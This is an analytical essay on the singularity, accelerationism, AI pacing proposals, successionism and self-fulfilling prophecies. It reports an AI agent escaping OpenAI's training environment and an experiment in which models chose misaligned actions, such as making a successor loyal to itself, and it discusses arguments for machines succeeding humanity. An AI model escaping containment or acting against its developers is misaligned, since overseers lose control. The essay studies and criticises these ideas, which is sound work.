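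Ancient Greek philosophers called this puzzle the idle argument. If fate has decided that you will recover from an illness, there seems to be no point in calling a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Calvin similarly thought that preaching was how God brought the chosen to faith. It is consistent to work for an inevitable outcome if the work is part of what makes it inevitable.

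Chrysippus's reply works as a defense of the preacher only if "inevitable" means that people will in fact do what brings the outcome about, rather than that it will come whatever they do. But if Mechanize's engineers are among the causes of full automation, regulators could be among the causes of its failure, and nobody knows in advance which group will succeed. Engineers who accept this reply also can't disclaim responsibility for what they bring about.

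Mechanize's founders would more naturally say that somebody else will build the machines if they don't, so their work changes only the date. Marx similarly wrote in *Capital* that a society can't skip a stage of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". On this view, advocacy affects when the outcome arrives and how much people suffer on the way, but not the outcome itself.

That position is consistent, and it can be a good reason to hurry. If automation will lead to cures, more people will die for each year those cures are delayed. *Water Above the Ocean* criticizes Mechanize but accepts this, and expects a campaign against self-driving cars to lead to deaths.

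But "the outcome" can cover very different things. The same essay uses the example of the British Empire, which its author thinks was bound to break up because Britain was too small to run it forever. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully. When India became independent, millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Someone who predicted in 1940 that the empire would break up, with only the date and the losses still undecided, would have been right but would have left out nearly everything that mattered to the people living in it.

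Full automation leaves just as much undecided. Barnett himself, in an article that Drago quotes, guessed that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize's founders expect taxes, investments and charity to support people instead. Whether they do will depend on who holds power when wages fall, and that could easily be different if the economy is automated in 2030 rather than 2060.

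The date matters even more if the change is irreversible, because people couldn't correct their mistakes afterwards. Suppose it takes ten years to learn how to control a superintelligence and somebody can build one in five. A five-year delay would then determine whether people control it. Determinists also need to explain why delays can't add up. If people can postpone something for a year, they might be able to do it again the next year, and something they can always postpone isn't inevitable. Competition would explain why the delays run out, but only while the competitors fail to agree to wait.

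So the reply about date and cost works only if going faster doesn't change the result. To defend it, Mechanize's founders would have to show that full automation turns out well at any speed. According to *Water Above the Ocean*, they spend about a paragraph and a half on that question.

### Those who expect it and want to steer it

Many people who expect a singularity don't think it will go well without human effort. The Extropian movement wanted to overcome human limits through technology, and in 1991 one of its members, Mark Plus, defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring a singularity about and make it go well.

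Yudkowsky set out this view in *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, the year he co-founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to speed up the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be kind, and he began working on how to build a friendly one. By 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares were calling for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought throughout that superintelligence was possible.

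Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He agrees with e/acc that technology has done people enormous good, but he doesn't want all of it to go faster. He favors inventions that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses and software that is very hard to break into. Drago likewise argues that nobody needs to build bigger arrows before building bigger shields.

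People have changed the order of inventions before. Governments subsidized solar panels for decades while coal was much cheaper, and the panels became cheap partly because factories learned from making so many of them. Drago calls this one of the clearest examples of steering a technology, but it took about forty years. Defenses against a new virus, such as air filters in every school and office, would also take a long time to install, whereas an attacker needs to release the virus in only one place. If AI research speeds up greatly, there may not be forty years to build such defenses.

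Buterin seems to recognize this. In a second essay, at the start of 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. The cut would give the defenders time, but it would rely on concentrated chip-making, which a decentralizer would otherwise want to break up.

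Sam Altman's change of emphasis is more surprising. Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" in an interview on 6 December 2026 for the podcast of Marc Andreessen's investment firm. But he was not very confident that a company could start full recursive self-improvement with "nothing" going wrong for people, so he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, adds that he reached this conclusion with regret and wants the limits to apply to all AI companies. Altman also said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", a more cautious claim than in June 2025, when he thought the event horizon had already been passed.

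A week before the interview, he and Greg Brockman had proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require a company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

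Altman and Brockman argue that everybody should accept the same limits, because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. Mechanize's founders agree that cautious companies would fall behind, but conclude that nobody can stop. Dearnaley's numbers show how shared limits could work. If a joint slowdown gave a 90% chance of a good result, a company that expects an 80% chance from racing would prefer the slowdown, provided it could be sure that its rivals were keeping to it. The companies would then mainly need a way to check on one another.

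Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman name no starting limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But he is right that no company could break these rules as they stand. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure for a cap, because it is pretraining loss on a different scale and, like that loss, leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could hold its perplexity steady while its models became much more capable.

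### What the brakes have done so far

On 30 November 2026, the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the risk depends on what people choose to do.

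Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers and their AI systems will keep working during the delay, so the company's next AI model will start later but with better methods, and its competitors will also keep working.

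Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and he may well be right about how much it sets Anthropic back. But a company can lose a large part of its lead while the technology as a whole hardly slows down. This is the best recent evidence for what Mechanize's founders say about acting alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

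A waiting period looks more promising. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. These are Lifland's median estimates of the delay, all of them very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
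|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Waiting periods slow the loop because each model must wait before it can help build the next. By Ord's result, any fixed minimum generation length rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, though a lot could still happen in six. The rule would also have to cover small improvements. Lifland generously assumes that it does, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could try to reach the same capabilities through many small improvements.

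OpenAI has also paused. Constantin reports that an AI agent got out of the closed environment where the company was training it, and that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So companies can pause even in a race, but none has yet stopped long enough to change their likely order of arrival much, or to give safety researchers more than a few extra weeks.

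Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to go further and pause AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop it first and the benefits are so large. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so China would have to agree to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

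In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips, and has room to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify racing to the front to set an example.

The strongest proposed federal limit on AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Casar has said he will then prioritize a narrower ban on recursive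 self-improvement.

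## Would it be good if machines took humanity's place?

Most people who want legal limits on AI assume that humanity should keep its place, but Land and several distinguished AI researchers don't. They don't all have the same future in mind, because a singularity could leave people in at least four very different positions.

Machines might serve people, as Good hoped a docile one would. People might merge with machines, as Kurzweil expects. Machines might succeed people the way children succeed their parents, which was the view of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Or they might discard people, as Land predicts they will once technocapital no longer needs a host. Accelerationists disagree about which of these to accept:

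| Outcome | Accelerationists who accept it |
|---|---|
| Machines serve people | Srnicek and Williams, who want automation to give people free time; Andreessen, who expects it to support billions more of them |
| People merge with machines | Buterin, who favors linking brains to computers so that people can keep up; Brassier, who sees no fixed limit to how far people may change themselves |
| Machines succeed people | Verdon, who expects some humans to merge with machines and others to die out slowly |
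| Machines discard people | Land |

A reason to build AI can also be a reason not to let it replace humanity. Anyone who wants AI because it will cure diseases, for example, wants people to survive and benefit from the cures.

### Mind children

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his view in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1995 he told *Wired* that "we can also build new children who are properly suited for the new conditions", according to Elon University's collection. The magazine's headline said he expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace us, but wasn't worried because they would love us. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) compares the progress of robots to evolution. In it, he judged the best robots of the time to be on a par with simple invertebrates, and expected them to reach the level of reptiles within the decade and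 to learn like mammals within the next half century.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with the weaknesses of the body and the brain. Experiments suggested that people can store only about two bits of information a second. At that rate, somebody who studied twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to replace their organs one by one, and eventually their brains, and so turn themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

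But replacing your own brain piece by piece is very different from building a robot, because you survive the replacement if it works as Minsky hoped. A robot that a company builds from scratch isn't you, so you will still die even if you are fond of it.

The comparison with children fits today's AI in one respect, because companies train it on an enormous amount of human writing. Moravec could hardly have counted on such a direct inheritance in 1988. But raising something doesn't guarantee that it will treat you well. Reed warblers, for example, feed a cuckoo chick after it has pushed their eggs out of the nest.

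### Can a superintelligence want anything at all?

Land thinks no human inheritance could last in a mind that keeps getting more intelligent. He argued this in a series of blog posts attacking the orthogonality thesis in the 2010s.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, defined the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the final goal of making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on one island.

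Bostrom argues that even a brilliant machine might keep pursuing paperclips, because a strong enough desire for them could outweigh any moral belief. The machine might also be superb at planning but lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

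Land doesn't expect intelligent machines to be kind either. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay alive, gather resources and become more capable. Bostrom accepts this, and Land starts from it too. In a post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land concluded that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He reasons that more intelligence helps an agent get whatever it wants, so an agent that stops improving itself to do something else will fall behind one that never stops. In the long run, he thinks, the only goal left will be intelligence itself.

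Land adds that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means. For instance, animals needed sugar for energy, and people now enjoy it for its own sake. This is plausible, but it supports Bostrom's view more than Land's. Evolution turned things that helped animals reproduce into many different ends, including sweetness, friendship and probably music. People pursue these even when they have decided not to reproduce, so goals evidently don't have to serve the process that produced them.

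Something can be useful for every goal without being a final goal itself. Suppose a machine has ten days and starts out able to make one paperclip a day. It can spend any day redesigning itself instead, which doubles its speed. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it can redesign itself for eight days and then make 256 paperclips on each of the last two, for a total of 512. (Nine days of redesign and one of work would also produce 512.) A machine whose only goal was intelligence would redesign itself on all ten days. Nobody could tell the two machines apart for the first eight days, though only the second has intelligence as a final goal.

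Bostrom points out that an agent may prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence takes too many resources. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Land's post *Will-to-Think* is about what a thinking being ought to choose. Yudkowsky had imagined Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Land changed the pill to one that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also alter his values in ways he can't foresee. He asked whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He argued that anyone who gives reasons for refusing the pill is already relying on thought.

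But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, take a quarter of this one, or first work out which of his values he could bear to lose. All of these involve thinking, but none requires him to value thinking above everything else. Similarly, patients can trust a surgeon's judgment about how to operate without letting the surgeon decide whether they want to live.

Land is right that thinking changes what people value. Few adults would want to be bound for life by what they believed at fifteen. That is a good reason to leave room for our values to develop, but it hardly justifies taking a pill that might replace them with any values at all.

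### What selection would favor

Land's best answer is that competition will decide which logically possible minds actually exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that follows Land, grants that a genius devoted to paperclips could exist but doubts that it would last against rivals. It would have to keep fitting the idea of a paperclip into each new theory of the world, and go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training. It would also have to turn down redesigns that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wanted only more capability would have none of these handicaps.

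Nobody has measured these disadvantages, and they may be trivial for a machine that can run a civilization. The bigger problem is that selection acts on what agents do, whatever their motives. A sensible paperclip maximizer with a dangerous rival would put off making paperclips for as long as they were competing.

When extra thinking uses more resources than it gains, selection works against anyone who loves thinking for its own sake. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, while bacteria have thrived without brains. A reader of the essay suggests that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might similarly beat a few brilliant ones. The author replies that ants, the reader's example, aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

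Land's argument would be strongest if the rewards of greater intelligence never ran out and the competition never ended. The possible ceilings Ord describes make endless rewards doubtful, and the competition would end if one machine defeated all the others. The essay calls this the real crux, and answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its copies and watch for new threats. Those tasks would give it a good reason to stay clever, but it would need only enough intelligence to stay in charge, and could spend the rest of its resources on paperclips.

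Researchers could test part of this theory. The author would count against it any finding that agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow, fixed goals in complex environments, or that AI models keep the goals they were trained on while their understanding of the world changes greatly.

### Is a more capable mind worth more?

Even if only minds that pursue intelligence can last, it doesn't follow that we should welcome them, since things can last without being good. Negarestani's account of the "inhuman" gave reason the authority that Land gives to competition, and he returned to this disagreement in a deliberately rude talk. In the text, Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he objects to any position that "immunizes itself against reasons". Treating whatever wins as right by definition does this, because it rules out any argument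 that the wrong side won.

People don't usually apply Land's standard. We don't think a brilliant person has a better claim to life than a slow one, or that a chess program's existence is worth more than a chess player's. Greater capability can make a mind more useful to others, but it makes the mind's own existence better only if it also brings something worth having, such as deeper friendships or a richer experience of the world, and a machine might have no experience at all.

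Minsky dismissed the worry that machines might not be conscious. He thought philosophers who said machines lacked consciousness were assuming "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He also predicted that anyone who saw a machine try another method whenever it got stuck would think it was conscious. AI agents now do this routinely, and people still disagree about whether they are conscious. Minsky's argument works better against the claim that machines can't think than against the fear that they might think without feeling anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a Disneyland without children as an image of a world with marvelous technology and nobody there to enjoy it.

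*No Strong Orthogonality* objects that people often treat a future without humans at its center as a future without value, when other kinds of mind might also produce understanding, agency and beauty. That is a fair point, and a galaxy full of happy, curious machines would surely contain a great deal of value. But it would matter whether they really were happy and curious or only behaved that way. Nobody has a reliable test for this, so replacing humanity with machines soon would mean risking everything people know to be valuable on a guess.

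### Sutton's offspring

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI or people enhanced by it will inevitably succeed humanity, and he encourages people to feel good about it. In September 2025 he gave Patel, a podcast host, a four-part argument: humanity has no single point of view and no organization able to impose one; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

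The last step is less certain than he suggests. Intelligence helps people get power, but physicists rarely run countries, and many powerful people employ advisers smarter than themselves. A superintelligence might be far better than a physicist at getting power, but it would also have to want power, and according to Bostrom's thesis, whether it does depends on its goals.

Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his forecast. He sees the universe as passing from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings. People have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks building new ones would be a triumph. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard the machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified by them. He warns people against feeling entitled to run the future because they were here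 first.

Patel accepted the forecast but was not reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence anyway, and that he thinks the world today is "pretty bad". Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have wanted change without wanting the Bolshevik Revolution. Patel would try to give AIs integrity and honesty, as parents do with children, while leaving them free to make their own lives.

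Sutton then added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". His forecast seems hard to reconcile with this condition. If succession is inevitable, people can't refuse it, and if nobody can speak for all of humanity, as the first part of his argument holds, nobody can agree to it for everyone. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks what would make a successor "worthy". That is a better question than whether the successor is our offspring, but a worthy successor could still take over without our permission.

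### Would anyone be wronged?

Machines that killed people or drove them from their homes would wrong those people, however wonderful the machines were. It is harder to say who would be wronged if people lived long, comfortable lives and had fewer and fewer children until only machines were left. No one would have died early, and people who are never born can't be wronged.

Even so, the last human generations might lose something. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do depends on other people coming after us. Somebody working on a cure for cancer would have little reason to go on if no one would be left to need it. Machine successors might continue some of these projects, such as finishing a proof or looking after a library, but they couldn't carry on a family in the sense that most parents want.

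Pollack gives the plainest humanist answer to Land. He argues that Land can't know that nothing beyond nature gives human life a purpose, and that if nothing does, everyone is free to choose goals, including the happiness of human societies or loving one's neighbor. Land calls ordinary human concerns "monkey business", so Pollack concludes, "I'm with the monkeys." His argument shows that Land's view of nature gives nobody else a reason to share his preference for intelligence, though it doesn't show that Land is wrong to have it.

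In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and much wiser aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left to ask humans who accepted this reasoning was whose side they were on. A successionist will call siding with humanity prejudice, as Williams expected, but people don't usually think they need an impartial argument before they defend their own children.

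### The dispute of November 2026

Few heads of AI companies openly favor succession, but in November 2026 they argued in public about letting superintelligent AI make decisions that people now make, which could be a step toward succession.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people would give up authority to superintelligent AI without coming to harm, and should do so in many cases. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

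Mills also collected Amodei's public remarks. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024, he described AI systems leading scientific research and giving humans orders. He also imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps on principles derived from human values. But he also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things, even where they make worse decisions than AI.

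Amodei replied the same day, as Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will". He compared government by AI to autocracy and said greater efficiency could not justify autocracy. He was more willing to let AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

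Mills reported that some employees favored giving AI some authority. Amodei answered that he himself didn't want people to give up free will, which doesn't contradict her report. Outsiders can't check what employees said in private, but they can check Amodei's own remarks, which fall short of calling for AI to govern. The economy he imagined comes closest, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

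Amodei's rivals sounded firmer than he did. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since every company is automating more and more work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him. Amodei has a point, because OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher while Altman, its chief executive, promises that people will stay in control.

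Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* claims that both Amodei and Altman are interested in "post-humanity". Neither man's public statements in November went that far. Altman did write in 2017 that merging with machines was probably our best hope, but people are supposed to survive such a merger.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks may be hard to keep in practice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought, voting and consumer choice could lose much of their influence. Suppose AI systems draft a country's laws, predict their effects and advise the ministers who sign them. Each of these is a task, and the ministers can still say no, but they can't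 know when to do so if they can no longer tell good advice from bad.

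## Does belief in the singularity help to bring it about?

Ministers who expect machines to take over government may stop training officials who could govern without machines, which would help make the expectation come true. Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, his circle at Warwick, called this kind of self-fulfilling idea a hyperstition, a blend of "hyper" and "superstition".

The group's website, as quoted in *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, listed four characteristics of a hyperstition: it is an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a fiction that works as a time-traveling device, a "coincidence intensifier" and a "call to the Old Ones", the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Only the first can be tested. In *Hyperstition*, Carstens (2009) asked Land for an explanation that ordinary academics could follow, and Land called it "a positive feedback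 circuit including culture as a component". He said that hyperstitions cause their own reality, unlike superstitions, which are merely false. One of his examples was Jerusalem. Believers treated it as a city with a special destiny, and so put enough effort into it that it came to have one.

Land also told Carstens that such ideas are hints left in the present "out of the future". An ordinary forecast is enough to explain his examples, as it is for his "invasion from the future". He thought the fictional idea of cyberspace attracted the investment that made it real, but the novels came out before the investment, so the influence he described ran forward in time.

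Without the time travel, hyperstition is close to an older idea in sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumor that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. Merton's depositors cause the failure without realizing it, whereas Land wanted to make predictions come true this way on purpose.

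### What a forecast needs in order to cause its own truth

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a process in which people act on a belief and their action makes it true. He also requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which is a much harder test to pass. This matters because a forecast that comes true after many people believed it may just have been a good forecast.

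Merton's own example does badly on this test. Biggs reports that historians found that the American banks that failed in the 1930s, including in the Chicago panic of 1932, had already been weaker than those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often ruined sound banks, so most of the frightened depositors were probably right to doubt theirs.

An experiment with music shows that believing something can help make it true, within limits. Researchers let people download songs from a website that displayed how popular each song was, then secretly reversed the ranking. The worst songs became more popular and the best ones less so. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up.

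Whether a singularity happens depends partly on how much money companies spend on AI, which depends on what people expect. But it also depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it, and expectations don't change that.

### Moore's law as a timetable

Chip-making is the best example of people turning a technological forecast into a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Extrapolating from a handful of data points, he guessed that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

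In the early 1990s the American chip industry began to publish a roadmap based on this trend, and an international version followed. It set out how small the parts of each future generation of chips should be and which problems the industry had to solve first. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals and design software from many different companies, and a better lens is little use if the chemicals are three years late. With a shared timetable, each supplier could invest, expecting the others to be ready. Each chip maker also expected its rivals to keep to the timetable and feared falling behind. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

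But chips had been improving quickly for about thirty years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap can't have started the trend. It probably made progress steadier and perhaps somewhat faster, but it couldn't remove physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected to sell processors running at 10 gigahertz by 2011. Those chips would have become too hot, and ordinary processors still run at little more than half that speed.

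This history weakens one of Kurzweil's arguments. He treats the smoothness of the curve for computing as a sign of a deeper law of evolution, but for part of that curve engineers were working to a timetable drawn from the curve itself. (He can fairly reply that computing also became cheaper in the decades before anyone had heard of Moore.)

A roadmap for superintelligence would be harder to write than one for chips. Chip makers knew what a smaller transistor was and could list most of the obstacles to making one. AI companies can predict roughly how much lower the pretraining loss of a larger model will be, and they order chips on that basis. But nobody has a list of the inventions needed to get from today's models to a superintelligence.

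### What investors' money can buy

Belief in superhuman AI led to investment long before 2026. In 2010 the founders of the AI company DeepMind used the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to start, to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. By 2023 Yudkowsky had spent most of the previous twenty years warning people about human-level AI, but Altman wrote that year that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed it up. Altman credited him with getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

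If Altman is right, this is the clearest case of a hyperstition in the history of AI, though it may have affected when the technology arrived more than whether it did. Two of the main advances didn't require anyone to believe in a singularity. The Toronto researchers who set off the boom in 2012 were trying to recognize images, and the Google researchers who designed the basis of today's language models were working on translation.

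The sums are now far larger. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026. According to *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), a major part of its pitch was the claim that the industry is close to human-level AI or superintelligence, and by September the market valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

Anthropic filed its own prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its computing commitments at $750 billion. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about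 eleven years of revenue, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

Contracts like these can turn an expectation into an obligation. Mills notes that Anthropic has to make some of the payments even if demand falls, while its customers can cut back quickly. A company in that position needs a valuable use for an enormous number of chips, and the obvious choice is to build more capable models. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that its models may advance faster than its safety measures. The expectation of a singularity could therefore help make AI harder to control even if runaway growth never happens.

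Rivalry works in a similar way. Merton described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable and arm themselves against each other, until the weapons and suspicion help to start the war. AI companies that expect their rivals to build superintelligence have the same reason to hurry, and each can point to the others' hurry as proof that its expectation was right.

All this spending pays for attempts, and the attempts may fail. The growth equation from earlier shows what more money could change:

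dA/dt = k·A^(1+e)

Suppose that investors' enthusiasm doubles k, the overall pace, from 0.5 to 1 a year. If e is 0.5, A becomes infinite in two years instead of four. If e is −0.5, A reaches 9 instead of 4 after four years, but its growth rate still falls from 100% a year to 33% over that time. In this model, belief can make a runaway happen sooner but can't produce one if the returns to research are too low. Investors could keep growth from slowing by putting in more money every year, but only until they ran out of money or patience.

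Technology projects with committed believers and plenty of money have fallen short before. In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta after the "metaverse", a shared virtual world from a 1992 novel by Neal Stephenson. The division building it has since lost more than $70 billion, and most people still don't spend their days there. Japan's government was similarly disappointed by its Fifth Generation project, which spent ten years from 1982 trying to build computers that could reason.

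Investors can also fulfill a different prophecy, that the shares will go up. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised people in Boston a 50% return in 45 days from a trade in postal coupons that he never carried out. Biggs reports that the money coming in quadrupled every month, because Ponzi used each new deposit to pay earlier investors, who then told their friends. For months, investors' belief in high returns came true even though no trade was earning them. Anthropic is very different from Ponzi's company, since it sells a product that customers use. But a rising share price is just as poor a guide to whether superintelligence is coming, because the price can rise simply because more people expect it to.

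### What models learn from stories about AI

Language models learn from text, and a lot of that text is about AI. Some of it is science fiction about murderous computers, and some is research by people who worry that AI will deceive its makers. If a model learns from such text how an AI usually behaves, it may behave that way itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner popularized this worry in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its developers intend.

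Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four small models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most of the text about AI. For the third and fourth, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a dangerous temptation and gave in (third model) or resisted (fourth model).

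They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, adapted from the scenario *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

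| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Removing text about AI helped, but adding bad examples made the model's behavior only slightly worse, and only in the situations they described. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% may reflect no clear tendency rather than a tendency to behave badly.

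Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training as helpful assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Bad examples had a lasting effect only when the researchers added them late in training. The models were far weaker than current ones, they answered multiple-choice questions instead of acting, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once.

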